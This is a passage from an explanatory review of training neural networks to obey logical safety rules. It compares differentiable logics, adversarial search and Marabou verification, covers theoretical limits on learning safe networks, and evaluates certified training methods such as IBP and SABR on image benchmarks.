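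On Fashion-MNIST, with the same rule and radius, Marabou proved the rule in 23.2 ± 9.6 percent of cases for networks trained with QLL. It proved no cases for networks trained with DL2 or the temporal logic, or for the baseline.

### Why the search missed the violations

The search begins near an image that the network usually classifies correctly, so the rule usually holds at the start. The Gödel loss, like DL2's, is flat where the rule holds, so the search has no slope to follow. In the Gödel-trained networks, 95.3 percent of randomly chosen points obeyed the rule, compared with 94.7 percent of the points the search found, so the search was hardly better than random sampling at finding violations.

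Flinkow and colleagues then attacked every network again with the QLL loss, whose gradient stays nonzero when the rule holds. The share of images without a known violation fell from 94.7 to 0.3 percent for Gödel and from 70.4 to 23.1 percent for DL2. The earlier attacks had missed these violations because of the loss they used.

A flat loss also harms training, because the search supplies the inputs on which the network should learn the rule. In one of the dice experiments, for example, the rule was never to predict two opposite faces at once. Networks trained on it with Gödel or Łukasiewicz logic had exactly the same clean accuracy (83.8 ± 4.7 percent) and proof rate (12.4 ± 12.1 percent) as the baseline, including the standard deviations, probably because the logical loss never changed the weights.

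The clearest evidence comes from a rule with a single comparison: the correct label's score must stay above a fixed threshold. The rule contains no "and" or "or", so QLL and the temporal logic give it the same loss. DL2 differs only in clipping the loss to zero once the rule holds. On MNIST at radius 0.1, Marabou proved that the rule held in 24.2 ± 10.3 percent of cases for networks trained with DL2 and 93.4 ± 9.4 percent for those trained with the other two, with almost identical clean accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST at radius 0.2, the figures were 15.2 and 99.0 percent. Researchers call this rule "strong classification robustness", which is misleading because a classifier can satisfy it and still give another label a higher score than the correct one.

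These results also bear on shadow-lifting, the requirement that improving any part of an "and" improves the whole. Flinkow and colleagues think their experiments confirm its importance, although they acknowledge they could not separate its effect from that of the scale. But product logic has shadow-lifting and did no better than the other fuzzy logics, so a slope that remains after the rule is satisfied seems to matter more.

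The search misses violations even with a good loss. On a stricter dice rule, the search used the QLL loss to attack the QLL-trained networks and found no violations for about half of the images. Marabou proved the rule for 14.7 percent of all images and left 5.9 percent undecided, so the search missed a counterexample for roughly three images in ten.

### Rules about clothes and dice

The Fashion-MNIST rule on clothing and footwear allows a network to confuse a shirt with a coat but not with a sandal. The correct label for a clothing item must score at least as high as every footwear label, and the correct label for a footwear item must score at least as high as every clothing label. The dice rule is stricter. It requires the network to predict exactly one face from each opposite pair, because a photograph showing three faces of a die always includes one from each pair. The radius was 0.1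 for clothes and 4/255 (about 0.016) for dice.

| Trained with | Clothes: clean accuracy | Clothes: proved | Clothes: undecided | Dice: clean accuracy | Dice: proved | Dice: undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 87.4 ± 0.5 | 19.0 ± 0.0 | 1.8 ± 2.5 | 83.8 ± 4.7 | 6.2 ± 6.2 | 5.6 ± 3.0 |
| DL2 | 86.9 ± 0.8 | 31.0 ± 19.0 | 36.6 ± 11.8 | 83.7 ± 2.1 | 3.2 ± 3.0 | 6.5 ± 6.7 |
| Signal temporal | 87.2 ± 0.5 | 25.8 ± 11.9 | 35.0 ± 5.5 | 82.9 ± 3.4 | 10.6 ± 9.1 | 4.4 ± 2.1 |
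| QLL | 85.2 ± 1.7 | 87.2 ± 12.3 | 12.0 ± 11.7 | 82.5 ± 4.4 | 14.7 ± 10.3 | 5.9 ± 5.4 |

The introduction of the QLL paper gives a proof rate of 97.4 percent for clothes instead of 87.2 because the two figures come from different hardness settings. The higher figure is for hardness 1, where clean accuracy was 84.4 percent, and the lower one is for hardness 5. At hardness 2 and 10, the proof rates were 90.4 and 88.0 percent. QLL therefore beats DL2 by a wide margin at every setting, but its exact proof rate depends on the hardness the developer chooses.

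Random testing was even less informative than adversarial search. In the baseline networks, 99.9 percent of randomly chosen points obeyed the clothing rule, but Marabou found nearby counterexamples for about 79 percent of the images.

On dice, no method came close to success. QLL's 14.7 percent is ten of the 68 test images, and training with DL2 did slightly worse than training without a rule, though the difference was well within the spread. Results were much better for the easier rule, which forbids predicting two opposite faces together. QLL reached 82.9 ± 7.2 percent at its best hardness and the temporal logic reached 82.4 ± 18.9, but at hardness 5 the temporal logic was ahead, by 73.5 to 69.7. The paper's claim that QLL "consistently performs better" than every other logic is therefore too strong.

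Flinkow and colleagues describe their experiments as "purely demonstrative". They kept the networks small enough for Marabou to handle, with two convolutional layers of four and eight channels. They used the same training settings for every logic, which makes the comparison simple but may have put some logics at a disadvantage. Capucci, a co-author, devised QLL, so a replication by another group would be valuable. In February 2026, *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* called it unclear which logic suits training best, but QLL now has the best evidence for small classifiers.

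### What the 2024 comparison had already found

Search and proof had already given different results two years earlier. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024), in *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints*, trained MNIST networks to keep the correct label's score above a threshold at radius 0.4. Their search found no violation in networks trained with DL2 or with a fuzzy logic. They then ran Marabou on 500 test images, again with a limit of 30 seconds.

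For DL2, Marabou proved the rule near 73 images, found counterexamples near 283 and left 144 undecided. The paper excludes the undecided cases and reports that 20.5 percent were proved. For the fuzzy logic, the figure was 9.2 percent, from 27 proofs and 266 counterexamples. Marabou proved no cases for the baseline, although the search had found no violation for 79.7 percent of the images.

Most of the other experiments in that study only searched for violations, using each logic's own loss to guide the search. One rule allowed each output to change by at most 0.1 when the pixels of an MNIST image changed by up to 0.4. The share of images for which the search found no violation rose from 0.02 percent for the baseline to 80.8 percent for DL2 and 93.5 percent for the fuzzy logic, while clean accuracy fell from 99.2 percent to 93.0 and 91.0 percent, respectively. The improvement over the baseline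 is too large to dismiss, but the ranking of the two logics is less certain because a weaker attack makes a network look safer.

The study also found networks that satisfied a rule by avoiding the situations it covered. The rule for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, included conditions such as "if the score for cat is at least 0.1, then dog must score at least as high as frog". A network can satisfy this by never giving cats a high score, even in pictures of cats. With five of the eight logics, clean accuracy fell from 62.8 percent to between 13 and 19 percent. Under Łukasiewicz logic, the search found no violations for 97.1 percent of images, but the network classified only 18.7 percent of them correctly. A verifier would not have flagged this, because a rule whose "if" part is false counts as satisfied. Researchers therefore need to report clean accuracy alongside any measure of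 obedience.

### A gliding drone

Image classifiers are convenient for experiments, but safety properties matter most for controllers. In their 2025 framework paper, Flinkow and colleagues trained a neural network to control a small simulated drone modelled on the gliding seed of the Javan cucumber. The drone steers by shifting its centre of mass and should follow a straight line downwards. The network takes six numbers describing the drone's position, angle and motion, and outputs the position of the centre of mass.

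One rule requires the drone to pitch down whenever it is far above the line. The search found no violation for 34.4 percent of test inputs in the baseline network and for 98.4 percent after training with either DL2 or a fuzzy logic. Another rule requires the drone to pitch up when it is just above the line and already diving fast. The baseline broke this rule at every random point tested, while the networks trained on the rule always obeyed it at such points. For those trained networks, the search found no violation for 92 to 95 percent of inputs. Training on a rule can teach behaviour that the network did not learn from the data.

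Training on a rule made the networks less accurate. The baseline's typical error was about 3 percent of the range of possible outputs. The error was between 5 and 6 percent for networks trained on the first rule and as much as 18 percent for those trained on a rule that limits how sharply the output may change.

That paper did not include verification, but a companion study did, *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used Marabou to find the smallest distance above the line at which they could prove that the controller always pitches down. This distance was 46 for a network trained only on data, 30 with DL2 and 27 with Gödel logic. The improvement has little practical value, because training had used a distance of 2 and the horizontal positions in the model extend only to about 42. For the mirror-image rule,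 pitching up when below the line, the distance was 42 with every training method. Kessler and colleagues call the proved region "so wide as to be useless in real applications".

Their comparison also raises doubts about how much the logic contributed. Ordinary adversarial training, which only encouraged the output to vary smoothly around the data, also reached 30. The team warn that the networks differed in structure and perhaps in how well they flew the drone, and that they had unresolved problems with Marabou. Their results are therefore weak evidence for ranking the methods, but they show that a network can survive a search for violations on 98 percent of inputs and still have only a very weak proof.

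### A robot on a LEGO track

An older attempt failed at the verification stage. In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024) built a network of about 234,000 parameters that finds the centre of a LEGO road in images from a small wheeled robot. They collected 385 images and trained the network once on the images alone and once with an added rule that small changes to an image must not move the predicted centre far. They chose Gödel logic, partly because earlier experiments had suggested the choice of logic made little difference.

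During training, the network given the rule obeyed it much more often than the ordinary network did. The team then tried to prove that the networks obey the rule. Two verifiers could not process the network's structure, a third stopped with an error, and a fourth returned "unknown". Another tool, NNV, computed bounds on the output for one image, 112 pixels wide. When each pixel could change by up to 0.001, the bounds on the predicted horizontal position were 9 to 107 for the ordinary network and 8 to 107 for the one trained with the rule. At 0.01, the bounds covered the entire image for both networks.

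A tool that computes bounds can overestimate the true range, especially for networks with the max-pooling and tanh layers used here. These wide bounds therefore don't establish that the network is sensitive to small changes, which is how Bukhari and colleagues interpret them. The experiment doesn't establish whether the network obeyed the rule, but it does show that training on a rule does not automatically make a network easy to verify.

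### How much the training helps

The benefit is most reliable when developers train for a larger neighbourhood than they need. MNIST networks trained with QLL at radius 0.2 provably satisfied the rule for 46.0 percent of images at that radius and 88.2 ± 2.7 percent at radius 0.1. In the 2024 experiment by Flinkow and colleagues, the DL2 network trained at radius 0.4 had proofs for 93 percent of the decided images at radius 0.2, compared with less than 1 percent for the baseline. But the extra margin does not help when the loss lacks a useful slope. The Gödel-trained networks in the QLL study still had no proofs at half the training radius.

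None of these rates is a guarantee for the whole network. A low loss after training still allows violations that the search missed. Marabou's proofs do not depend on the search, but each covers only the neighbourhood of a single test image. Flinkow and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that even proofs for all 10,000 MNIST test images would not cover an image outside the dataset. Global properties, such as those for ACAS Xu and the drone, avoid this limitation.

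## Why does learning miss safe networks that exist?

Training can fail to produce a safe network for three reasons. There may be no network of the chosen size that is both safe and accurate. One may exist, but no algorithm can compute it from the available information. Or an algorithm could compute it, but gradient descent on a finite sample produces a different network. A larger network helps only if size is the obstacle.

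### Rare violations and finite samples

Suppose that a network's violations occupy one millionth of the input probability. The chance that 100,000 independent random samples miss them all is

$$(1-10^{-6})^{100{,}000} \approx e^{-0.1} \approx 0.90$$

The samples therefore contain no violations in nine cases out of ten. A developer would need about three million samples for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

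Knowing the formula helps because the developer can draw all the samples from the region it covers, but the same calculation then applies inside that region. Adversarial search can do better than sampling if the gradient of the loss leads it toward violations.

A network with a low average error can also have large errors at particular inputs. In *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) trained a network on 1,000 samples of a wavy function of one variable. Its average error was 0.0028, but its largest error was 0.19, almost 70 times as large.

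They then asked how many samples any algorithm needs to guarantee a small error at every input, if it knows only that the unknown function is a ReLU network of a given size. Take $d$ inputs between 0 and 1, $L$ layers up to $3d$ neurons wide, weights no larger than $c$, and a permitted error of 1/1024. The number of samples is then at least

$$2^d \, c^{dL} \, (3d)^{d(L-2)}$$

With five inputs and seven layers, as in ACAS Xu, and weights of at most 1, this is about $8 \times 10^{30}$. The number of samples needed for a small average error grows only polynomially with $d$. The gap arises because a ReLU network can be flat everywhere except for one narrow spike. Samples that miss the spike look the same as samples of a flat function, and the number of possible spike locations grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Choosing each sample based on the earlier ones does not avoid the bound.

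*Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner, 2025) gives more recent bounds for functions that small networks can approximate extremely well. Even for these functions, the guaranteed worst-case error falls no faster than about $N^{-1/d}$, where $N$ is the number of samples and $d$ is the number of input variables. With five input variables, halving this error takes at least 32 times as many samples.

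A safety property usually requires only that one inequality hold in a known region, not that the developer recover an unknown function everywhere. Berner and colleagues note that their theorem leaves room for algorithms that use extra knowledge about the target, and a written rule is such knowledge. This is a good reason to train on the rule itself instead of relying on the data to convey it.

### Does a safe network exist?

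A safe network usually exists. By the universal approximation theorem, neural networks with a continuous, non-polynomial activation function can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region to any desired accuracy. Suppose some continuous function satisfies property 3 with a margin, so that a turn always scores at least 0.1 below "clear of conflict". Any network whose scores stay within 0.04 of that function's scores then also satisfies property 3.

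The theorem sets no limit on the number of neurons and gives no procedure for finding the weights. A network of fixed size has limited capacity. With one input and one hidden layer of 50 ReLU units, for example, the graph of the output has at most 51 straight pieces. Each piece can cross the threshold between two classes at most once, so no such network can correctly classify 53 points whose labels alternate.

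Training can also fail because the data conflict with the rule. If the lookup table gave "clear of conflict" for a state in property 3's region, no network could both match the table there and satisfy the rule. Near-conflicts are also difficult, because a network's scores change continuously with its inputs. If the rule requires a turn at 1,800 feet and the table gives "clear of conflict" at 1,801, the order of the scores has to reverse within a foot. A large network can do this, but a smaller one may lose some accuracy or safety.

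### The instability theorem

Trained classifiers often change their answer after a tiny change to the input. *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2021) proves that for certain problems every accurate network of a given size has this flaw, although a stable and accurate network of another size exists.

Their proof uses classification functions made of stripes:

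$$f_a(x) = 1 \text{ if } \lceil a/x_1 \rceil \text{ is odd, and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Here $a$ is a number between 1/2 and 1, and the brackets mean rounding up. Only the first input, $x_1$, affects the label. For $a=1$ the label switches at 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which creates infinitely many stripes that get narrower as $x_1$ approaches zero. The data points lie inside the stripes. Their second input is a tiny positive number $\delta$ if the label is 1 and zero otherwise.

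The second input therefore reveals the label, and a small network can classify all the training and test data correctly using only that input. But shifting that input by $\delta$ flips the network's output, although the correct label stays the same. A network of the same size cannot classify by the stripes instead, because with enough data the labels alternate more often than its output can cross the threshold. A larger network can, and it is the stable network in the theorem. Adversarial training does not help at the original size, because the theorem covers every network of that size, however it is trained.

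The theorem needs a lot of data relative to the size of the network. To guarantee at least one unstable point, the number of training and test points must exceed a constant times

$$\big[(N_1+1)(N_2+1)\cdots(N_{L-1}+1)\big]^{3/2}$$

where $N_1, N_2, \ldots$ are the numbers of neurons in the hidden layers. One layer of 50 neurons gives 364. The six layers of an ACAS Xu network give about $2.3 \times 10^{15}$, far more than any realistic dataset unless the constant, which the theorem leaves open, is tiny. The promised stability is also weak. The radius within which the larger network is guaranteed to be stable shrinks with the fourth power of the amount of data, so doubling the data divides it by 16.

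The result depends on the network's size being fixed, but developers can and do enlarge their networks. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the methods have to change, not that the problem has no solution. They stress that the theorem holds for uncountably many functions, but the family $f_a$ has only one adjustable number, and the count doesn't measure how often such problems occur in practice.

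The theorem does not make every safety property unlearnable. Property 3 covers a single box and has no stripes, and the ACAS Xu networks that Katz and colleagues checked satisfy it even though their size is fixed.

### Safe and unsafe networks with the same loss

Choosing the right network size is not enough to ensure that learning finds a safe network. *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues, 2023) constructs data for which a stable and an unstable network have the same architecture and zero loss on both the training and test data. The weights of the two networks can be arbitrarily close. In the unstable network, nearly half of the data points lie exactly on the boundary between the classes. With $n$ inputs, a small random change to one of these points flips the network's answer with probability at least $1-2^{-n}$.

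Minimising the loss on the data cannot favour the stable network, because both networks have the same loss there. Keeping the weights small doesn't help either. Adversarial training might help, because it also evaluates the loss at shifted inputs, where the two networks differ. A logical loss over a neighbourhood might help for the same reason. However, checking every point in the neighbourhood can take too much computation when there are many inputs.

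### Where gradient descent ends up

A neural network's loss is generally a non-convex function of its weights. On a convex loss, any point where the gradient is zero is a global minimum. A non-convex loss can also have poor local minima and flat regions, so gradient descent may stop at a positive logical loss even though other weights would bring it to zero.

Many different networks may fit the training data with a loss near zero, and the training algorithm tends towards some of them more than others, a tendency called implicit bias. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) proves that this bias can favour networks that small changes to the training inputs can fool, even when robust networks exist.

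*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended this to unseen data. It studied networks with one hidden layer, trained on data in well-separated clusters. The distances between clusters are of order $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs to the network. A network exists that resists changes of that order. However, gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, converges to a network that classifies new data well but can be fooled by much smaller changes, and the same change works across test examples. This result holds at any width, so adding neurons alone doesn't remove the bias. Earlier theorems had suggested making networks larger, because they showed that networks with too few parameters cannot fit data smoothly.

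In other settings the bias helps, but extremely slowly. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) analyses a network with two ReLU neurons and two training points, at −1 and 1. The most robust boundary is at 0, and gradient descent converges to it once the network classifies both points correctly. But for almost all starting weights, the boundary's distance from 0 shrinks only in proportion to $1/\ln t$ after $t$ steps. Halving the distance therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

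These theorems concern training on data alone. They explain why an accurate network isn't necessarily robust, but they don't show that gradient descent has the same bias when the objective includes a logical loss.

### Networks that no algorithm can compute

Another main theorem in the 2021 paper applies to algorithms in general and does not involve local minima. Bastounis and colleagues consider training problems in which a network of the given size comes within a small tolerance of the lowest possible loss. They prove that no randomised algorithm can reliably compute even that network's outputs on the training points. For every such algorithm, there are training sets on which it succeeds with probability no better than about 1/2.

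The theorem assumes that the algorithm can read any finite number of digits of each input, but never the exact value. In the striped problem, if the second input is exactly zero at every point, no network of the given size fits all the labels. If it is positive at alternate points, however slightly, some network fits them perfectly. The best outputs differ between the two cases, but after any finite number of zeros the next digit could still be a one. Whether the algorithm treats the value as zero or as positive, it fails in one of the cases.

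This statement concerns nearly minimising a cost function on specially chosen data. It doesn't show that an algorithm must fail to find a network that satisfies a particular safety property, since such a network need not minimise the cost function.

Digital computers work with rounded numbers, and Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2024), in *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning*, examined how much this affects learning. They first confirmed that, for real-valued data, every learning algorithm has some network it cannot recover exactly from samples of the network's outputs. If a small error is acceptable, however, there is an algorithm that fits the samples from any such network to within that error. If the weights have a known bound, the fit also holds in a neighbourhood of each sample, so a sufficiently fine grid of samples can cover a whole bounded region.

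Boche and colleagues prove that when inputs and weights are whole numbers, some algorithm reproduces every network of a given architecture exactly on its training data. If the inputs also have a limited range, there are only finitely many, so a program can store the correct class for each one.

These results show what is possible in principle but not how to achieve it. Five 32-bit inputs have $2^{160}$ combinations (about $10^{48}$). Rounding also changes the problem. If no algorithm can solve the real-valued problem, then no algorithm can decide for every input whether the rounded version is close enough to the original.

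The reply works better against the computability theorem than against the instability theorem. On a fixed grid, an algorithm can tell whether the second input is zero. But one grid step in that input may be too small for a person to notice, and the output of an accurate network of limited size may still depend on it.

### What constrained learning guarantees

Constrained learning minimises the prediction loss while treating the rule as a requirement. Minimising the usual weighted sum of prediction loss and rule violation can miss the best permissible network. Suppose network A has a prediction loss of 0.1 and an average violation of 1.0, B has 0.6 and 0.5, and C has 1.0 and 0. If the developer can accept a violation of up to 0.5, B is the best choice. But minimising the loss plus $\lambda$ times the violation selects A for $\lambda$ below 0.9 and C above 0.9, and never B.

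Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, showed that this problem shrinks when the class of networks is rich enough. With convex losses, averaging the outputs of A and C gives a loss of at most 0.55 and a violation of at most 0.5, and a rich class contains a network close to that average. Their algorithm gives each training example its own weight $\lambda_n$ and alternates between training the network and updating the weights:

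$$\lambda_n \leftarrow \max\Big(0,\; \lambda_n + \tfrac{\eta}{N}\big(\ell(f_w(x_n),y_n) - c\big)\Big)$$

Here $\ell$ measures the violation, $c$ is the limit, $\eta$ is the step size and $N$ is the number of examples. An example's weight rises while its violation is above the limit and falls once the violation is below it.

They also proved that a requirement does not increase the number of samples needed, apart from a constant factor. With $V$ as a measure of the capacity of the class (its VC dimension), the number is of order

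$$\frac{V + \log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the samples, a network that solves the constrained problem on them is then nearly optimal and nearly obeys the requirements. If the requirement limits an average, the true average exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$, but the network may still violate the rule badly on individual inputs. If the requirement applies to each input, it holds except on a set of inputs with probability at most $\epsilon$. The guarantee does not limit how severe the violations in that set are.

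For a safety property, this is much weaker than a proof. If $\epsilon$ is one in a million, a controller that makes one decision per second could still break the rule about once every 12 days. Guaranteeing even that rate would take on the order of a trillion samples for each unit of $V$.

The theorem also assumes that training solves the constrained problem on the samples. The guarantee for the practical algorithm instead assumes that each training round nearly minimises the weighted loss, which gradient descent does not ensure. Later, *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (2021) extended the theory to non-convex losses, and *AL-CoLe* (2025) extended it to a different way of penalising violations. The guarantees still allow a small excess that depends on the number of samples.

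Chamon and Ribeiro trained a network to predict people's income and required that the prediction for each person barely change when the recorded gender was reversed. A network trained without this constraint changed its answer for about 8 percent of the test cases. The constrained network gave the same answer in more than 99 percent of them, but this does not guarantee the same answer for everyone.

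*Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much can depend on the rarest inputs. The task is to choose a number $\theta$ as close to 1 as possible, subject to $\theta \le x$ for essentially every $x$ that can occur between 0 and 1. The correct answer is 0, because $x$ can be arbitrarily close to 0. A learner that sees only samples of $x$ chooses the smallest one. If all values of $x$ are equally likely, a million samples bring the answer to about 0.000001. But if values near 0 are extremely rare, with the probability of falling below $x$ shrinking like $e^{-1/x}$, a million samples bring it only to about 0.07, and a trillion to about 0.04. In both cases, the answer learned from $n$ samples violates the rule with a probability of only about $1/n$, so the guarantee of near-satisfaction holds even though the answer can remain far from 0.

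Such rare but decisive inputs require very large weights $\lambda_n$ in the algorithm. Boero and colleagues propose capping the weights, which in effect relaxes the requirement at a few difficult examples. This improves the statistical guarantee and can give smoother solutions. But for a safety property, the difficult examples may be the dangerous ones, and relaxing the requirement there permits the violations that training was supposed to remove.

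## Can a network be trained to be easy to prove safe?

Developers can train a network so that a verifier succeeds on it far more often. The technique is certified training, and it minimises a computed upper bound on the worst-case loss instead of the loss at the worst input found. The true worst case lies between the two:

$$\text{loss at the worst input found} \;\le\; \max_{x'\in B}\mathcal{L}(x',y;f_w) \;\le\; \text{computed upper bound}$$

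Training with adversarial search reduces the worst violation that the search finds, but the true worst case can remain high. Training can instead reduce a proven upper bound, which the true worst case cannot exceed. However, this bound can be far above the true worst case, and training then adjusts the network to reduce violations that do not exist.

For a classifier with scores $f_i$ and correct label $y$, the usual prediction loss is

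$$\log\Big(1+\sum_{i\ne y} e^{\,f_i-f_y}\Big)$$

Certified training replaces each difference $f_i-f_y$ with an upper bound that holds for the whole region. If the resulting loss is below $\log 2$ (about 0.69), the exponentials of these bounds sum to less than 1, so every difference is negative and the correct label has the highest score everywhere in the region. An equally low loss from a search would not prove this, because a search can miss the worst input.

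### Interval bound propagation

The best current methods compute the bound by interval bound propagation (IBP), as Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) explain in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. IBP gives every neuron a lower and an upper bound and passes both through the network layer by layer. For a linear layer with weights $W$ and constants $b$, it is convenient to describe the incoming box by its centre $c$ and its radius $r$ in each direction:

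$$c' = Wc+b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

Here $|W|$ is $W$ with every minus sign removed. The new bounds are $l=c'-r'$ and $u=c'+r'$. A ReLU then turns them into $\max(0,l)$ and $\max(0,u)$. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

The bounds are always valid but often too wide, because IBP does not keep track of how neurons depend on each other. Take a network with one input and two ReLU neurons:

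$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x), \qquad -1\le x\le 1$$

This is the absolute value of $x$, so $y$ lies between 0 and 1. IBP bounds each ReLU between 0 and 1, then adds the bounds to get a range of 0 to 2 for $y$. The two neurons can never both be 1, but IBP misses this because it bounds each neuron separately. It therefore cannot prove the property "$y$ is at most 1.5", even though the property is true.

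Splitting the input at 0 solves the problem. For $x$ between −1 and 0, the first ReLU is 0 and the second is at most 1, so $y$ is at most 1. The same argument works for the other half, so the property holds over the whole input range.

Changing the network also solves it. The network

$$y=1-\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)\big)$$

gives the same output for every $x$ between −1 and 1, but the extra layer cuts off anything above 1, so IBP now gives exactly 0 to 1 without any splitting. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, give a similar pair of networks that compute the same function. For one of them IBP gives the exact range, 0 to 1, and for the other it gives 0 to 1.5. Whether IBP can prove a property thus depends on the weights as well as on the function they compute, and certified training looks for weights that suit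 IBP.

### Four ways to train on bounds

At the start of training, IBP bounds are usually too wide to be useful. A neuron with 50 inputs and weights of ±0.1 multiplies the radius by 5, so six such layers can multiply it by more than 15,000. Gowal and colleagues, who introduced IBP training, therefore started with a radius of zero and raised it slowly over hundreds of passes through the data. They also gradually gave the ordinary loss less weight and the bound more. Later researchers found better starting weights and shortened this phase.

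CROWN-IBP computes tighter bounds. It uses IBP for the inner layers but bounds the final output with CROWN. CROWN encloses each ReLU between two straight lines, which retains some of the dependence between neurons. In the example, the upper lines are $(1+x)/2$ for the first ReLU and $(1-x)/2$ for the second. They add up to 1, so CROWN proves that $y$ is at most 1 without splitting. During training, CROWN-IBP can shift gradually from these bounds to plain IBP.

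SABR and MTL-IBP combine bounds with adversarial search. SABR first searches for a bad input and then applies IBP only to a small box around it, which lies inside the full region. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the IBP loss and the loss at the input found:

$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{IBP}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{search}}$$

Neither number is a guaranteed upper bound. If we double the second term of the example, so that $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and treat $y$ itself as the loss, the worst input is $x=-1$, where $y=2$. A search that starts at $x=0.5$ moves away from it and stops at $x=1$, where $y=1$.

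| Method | What it computes | Result (true worst case: 2) | Sound upper bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial search | loss at the input found | 1 | no |
| IBP | interval bounds for the full region | 3 | yes |
| CROWN-IBP | interval bounds inside, linear bounds for the output | 2 | yes |
| SABR | interval bounds for the box from 0.6 to 1 | 1 | no |
| MTL-IBP, $\alpha=0.1$ | 0.1 × IBP loss + 0.9 × search loss | 1.2 | no |

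A low SABR or MTL-IBP loss does not prove that a network is safe, but this does not weaken the final guarantee, which comes from the verifier.

An unsound loss, or a very loose bound, can be a good training signal. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) notes that training on tighter linear bounds alone has consistently worked less well than training on IBP. One explanation in the literature is that the tighter bounds change more abruptly with the weights, which makes gradient descent harder. However, pure IBP training penalises sensitivity to the input so heavily that the network also loses sensitivity it needs to tell the classes apart. Adding the search loss lets developers reduce that penalty.

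### Results on photographs

Researchers measure the outcome by clean accuracy and certified accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier proves that the network gives the correct label throughout a neighbourhood of the image.

Most earlier papers compared one hand-tuned network per method, so the ranking depended on how well each team had tuned its settings and which of the two accuracies it favoured. Kaulen and colleagues chose the settings by automatic search instead, with 300 trials per benchmark in three runs of 100. They used CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. All networks in the main comparison had the same seven-layer design. The verifier had up to 1,000 seconds per image.

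For each method, the table shows the setting with the highest certified accuracy among those that Kaulen and colleagues list in their appendix. Each entry gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent. A radius of 2/255 means every colour value may change by up to 2 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

| Method | CIFAR-10, radius 2/255 | CIFAR-10, radius 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, radius 1/255 |
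|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.2 / 56.0 | 51.0 / 35.4 | 32.1 / 21.6 |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.3 / 60.9 | 52.5 / 34.4 | 30.8 / 22.2 |
| SABR | 80.2 / 64.4 | 54.9 / 35.0 | 40.6 / 28.9 |
| MTL-IBP | 79.9 / 64.5 | 54.2 / 35.3 | 39.8 / 30.7 |

At the small radii, the newer methods SABR and MTL-IBP are clearly better on both measures. At 8/255, all four methods are within one point of each other in certified accuracy, and plain IBP does as well as any. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks with different random seeds, the standard deviation reached half a point, so the order of IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR in that column is not reliable. Baader and colleagues gave the best result in 2019 as 32.0 percent certified and 49.5 percent clean accuracy. Work on this approach has therefore added about three points of certified accuracy in seven years. Ordinary networks classify more than 95 percent of CIFAR-10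 images correctly.

Better tuning accounts for part of the improvement over published results. The original SABR paper reported 20.5 percent certified accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 28.9 percent here. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN-IBP's clean accuracy is about five points higher than originally published, and its certified accuracy is about six points higher.

No single setting is best, because raising clean accuracy tends to lower certified accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, another SABR network reached 42.1 percent clean and 27.4 percent certified accuracy. Its clean accuracy is 1.5 points higher than that of the SABR network in the table, and its certified accuracy is 1.4 points lower. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compare whole Pareto fronts, the sets of networks for which neither accuracy can improve without a loss in the other. At the small radii, SABR does best when clean accuracy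 matters most, and MTL-IBP does best when certified accuracy matters most.

All these figures are somewhat too high because Kaulen and colleagues, like most of the field, chose the settings by their results on the test images. The chosen settings therefore partly fit the peculiarities of those images. To measure the effect, they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments but chose the settings on a fifth of the training images instead. On the test images, every resulting front was strictly worse at 2/255, and almost all were at 8/255. Some of the gap may exist because holding back those images left less data for training. Still, their conclusion that earlier work substantially overstated how well certified training generalises is reasonable.

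The newer networks are also harder to prove safe than their certified accuracy suggests. Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks with the settings from earlier papers and checked them with CROWN alone, which is much faster than a complete verifier. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN proved 53 percent of cases for IBP and 54 percent for CROWN-IBP, but only 50 percent for MTL-IBP and 46 percent for SABR. These last two, the newer methods, do better only when a complete verifier can spend a long time on each image. Verifying the selected MTL-IBP networks at this radius took 1,311 hours. Lowering the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image cut the total to 208 hours and left the front unchanged. Kaulen and colleagues recommend that the field aim for proofs that take little computation.

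### Robust networks without proofs

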